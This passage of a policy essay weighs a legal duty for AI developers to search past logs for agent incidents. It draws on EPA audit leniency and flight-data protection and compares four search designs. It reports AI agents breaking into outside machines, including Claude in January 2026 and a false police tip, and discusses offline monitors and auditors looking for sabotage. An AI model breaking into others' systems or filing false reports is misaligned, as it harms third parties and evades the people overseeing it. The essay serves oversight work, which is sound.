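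Research on the policy's effects is mixed. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations that companies disclosed with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement, and found that the disclosed ones were typically minor and more often concerned reporting than emissions. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Short and Toffel, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance. However, companies choose whether to disclose, and the ones that do may be more willing to improve anyway.

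The finding about enforcement matters most for AI. The EPA can offer leniency because it can also inspect factories and fine their owners. Nobody routinely inspects AI developers' logs, and most of the 2026 incidents fall below the state laws' thresholds. A promise of leniency would therefore be worth little to developers, who don't expect a penalty without it.

Another obstacle to copying the policy is that the EPA gives no leniency for violations found through monitoring that the law already requires. If a law required log searches, the same condition would deny developers leniency for any incidents those searches found.

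### Protection for flight data

Aviation regulators have combined compulsory searching with protection for the data. Pilots and airlines were wary at first of searching flight data for signs of danger, because the same data could prove that someone had broken a rule. In *Efforts to Implement Flight Operational Quality Assurance Programs* (1997), the US General Accounting Office reported that concerns about protecting the data were the main obstacle to major US airlines adopting such programs.

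Since 2001, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule has barred the agency from using data from an airline's approved flight-data programme to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. To get that protection, an airline needs an FAA-approved plan and must give the agency combined data from its flights. It must also correct the problems it finds, and the FAA can withdraw its approval if it doesn't. The agency can still punish a violation that it can prove with other evidence, even if the programme also recorded it.

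Airlines' programmes for analysing flight data are voluntary in the United States. But since 2005, standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, have required airlines to run non-punitive programmes that analyse flight data from aeroplanes heavier than 27 tonnes. This is close to a standing duty to search past logs, and it shows that such a duty doesn't have to mean punishment for what the search finds.

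The effect on accidents is hard to isolate because airlines installed better ground-warning equipment and changed their training in the same years. There is stronger evidence that protection made airlines more willing to take part.

A similar rule for AI could bar regulators from basing a fine on the findings of an approved search, if the developer tells the victims on time and fixes the cause. It shouldn't excuse the developer from paying for damage. People harmed by an airline's bad landing are usually its passengers, and the airline already owes them a safe flight. But the victims of an AI break-in may never have heard of the developer, so they shouldn't have to give up their claims to encourage it to search. Leaving those claims intact would give developers less incentive to search than full protection would, but it would be fairer.

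### Four designs for a search duty

A standing duty could take several forms. The costs below cover only model use, and the first three assume an illustrative $4 per long transcript.

| Design | Scope | Cost of using models | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | Every relevant log that exists on a given date | About $564,000 for 141,006 test runs | Misses logs left off the list, and is soon out of date |
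| Search triggered by another developer's report | Runs in the same environment, or with the same behaviour | $32,000 for 8,000 runs | Nobody searches until someone else finds an incident |
| Periodic search | New high-risk runs, and older ones when there is a new question | $800,000 a year for 50,000 runs a quarter | Becomes a routine that asks the same question each time |
| Search by an outside auditor | Whatever the agreement allows | About $400,000 for METR's work at OpenAI | The developer keeps the auditor away from the incident |

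Anthropic called for a single search when it published its July findings: "We encourage other AI labs to perform similar reviews." The response has been uneven. METR scanned its own tests, and Meta promised a retrospective on its incident. OpenAI has searched on a much larger scale, but its review began because of its own attack. Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that the organisations notified include four Australian government bodies. A single search makes sense for any developer that has never done one, because the oldest unreported break-ins are in the backlog, but a permanent rule requiring only one search would not cover later logs.

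The federal agencies' October practices come closest to recommending a triggered search. They advise a developer to investigate, after an incident, whether similar agents were involved or have the same failure of control. They also recommend that people verify the key facts and that a model from a different family cross-check them. But this advice covers only a developer's own incidents. A broader rule would require other developers to search their logs when one developer reports a serious incident.

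A rule requiring developers to search their past logs when another developer reports an incident would take little work to follow and would give them something specific to look for. Anthropic did this voluntarily in July. The rule would need a severity threshold, because no company can run a separate search for each of the tens of thousands of episodes that OpenAI and Anthropic are examining. The larger weakness is that no one would have to search until some developer had found and reported an incident. Claude broke into an outside machine in January 2026, and no other developer's report would have led anyone to look for it before July.

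A periodic search doesn't depend on someone else's discovery. If a developer searches every quarter, the next search begins about 45 days after an incident on average, and 90 days at most. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip, so a quarterly search might not have found it sooner. A monthly search would have begun within about 30 days. The January break-in took about seven months to find, and even a quarterly search could have revealed the open connection before most of the later break-ins.

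Several sources argue for something close to a standing duty, but none proposes a law requiring developers to search old logs on a schedule. Sidhu and colleagues call the lack of standard requirements for monitoring and reporting a significant gap, and point out that offline monitors that periodically review accumulated logs can catch failures that real-time monitors miss. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI can do. Lowenstein Sandler tells companies that use AI agents to ask who reviews the logs, how often, and what prompts a closer look, and to check whether their contracts require vendors to notify them of incidents.

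Customers could therefore create a duty by contract before any legislature does. Courts could create a similar one, since National Law Review expects the voluntary federal practices to become the benchmark for reasonable conduct. No developer appears to have publicly committed to a schedule for searching old logs again. Repeat searches matter because each new kind of incident gives a developer something new to look for in records it has already searched.

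An outside auditor has less reason than the developer to avoid finding something embarrassing. But developers have so far had a large say in where auditors look. OpenAI, for example, set the dates for the Hugging Face investigation. In November, OpenAI announced a pilot that gives Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce access to its internal systems. Inc. Russia reports that this will include experimental models, training data, source code and monitoring systems. Apollo, which will look for signs of sabotage, can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property.

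This is much better access than outsiders had in the spring, and it may suit research into how a model behaves. It is badly suited to finding an unknown incident, which may have happened in a period that nobody thought to include in the agreement. An auditor looking for unknown incidents should be able to get a list of all runs from billing or computing records, draw its own sample and ask for the transcripts. The developer would have to explain any missing transcripts.

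There may also be too few auditors. METR is already working with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and its investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered less than three weeks of one company's records. If every developer had to hire an outside auditor, most would have to wait or use someone with much less experience. For the next few years, it would be more practical for developers to search their own logs and for auditors to check a sample of that work, starting with the hacking tests.
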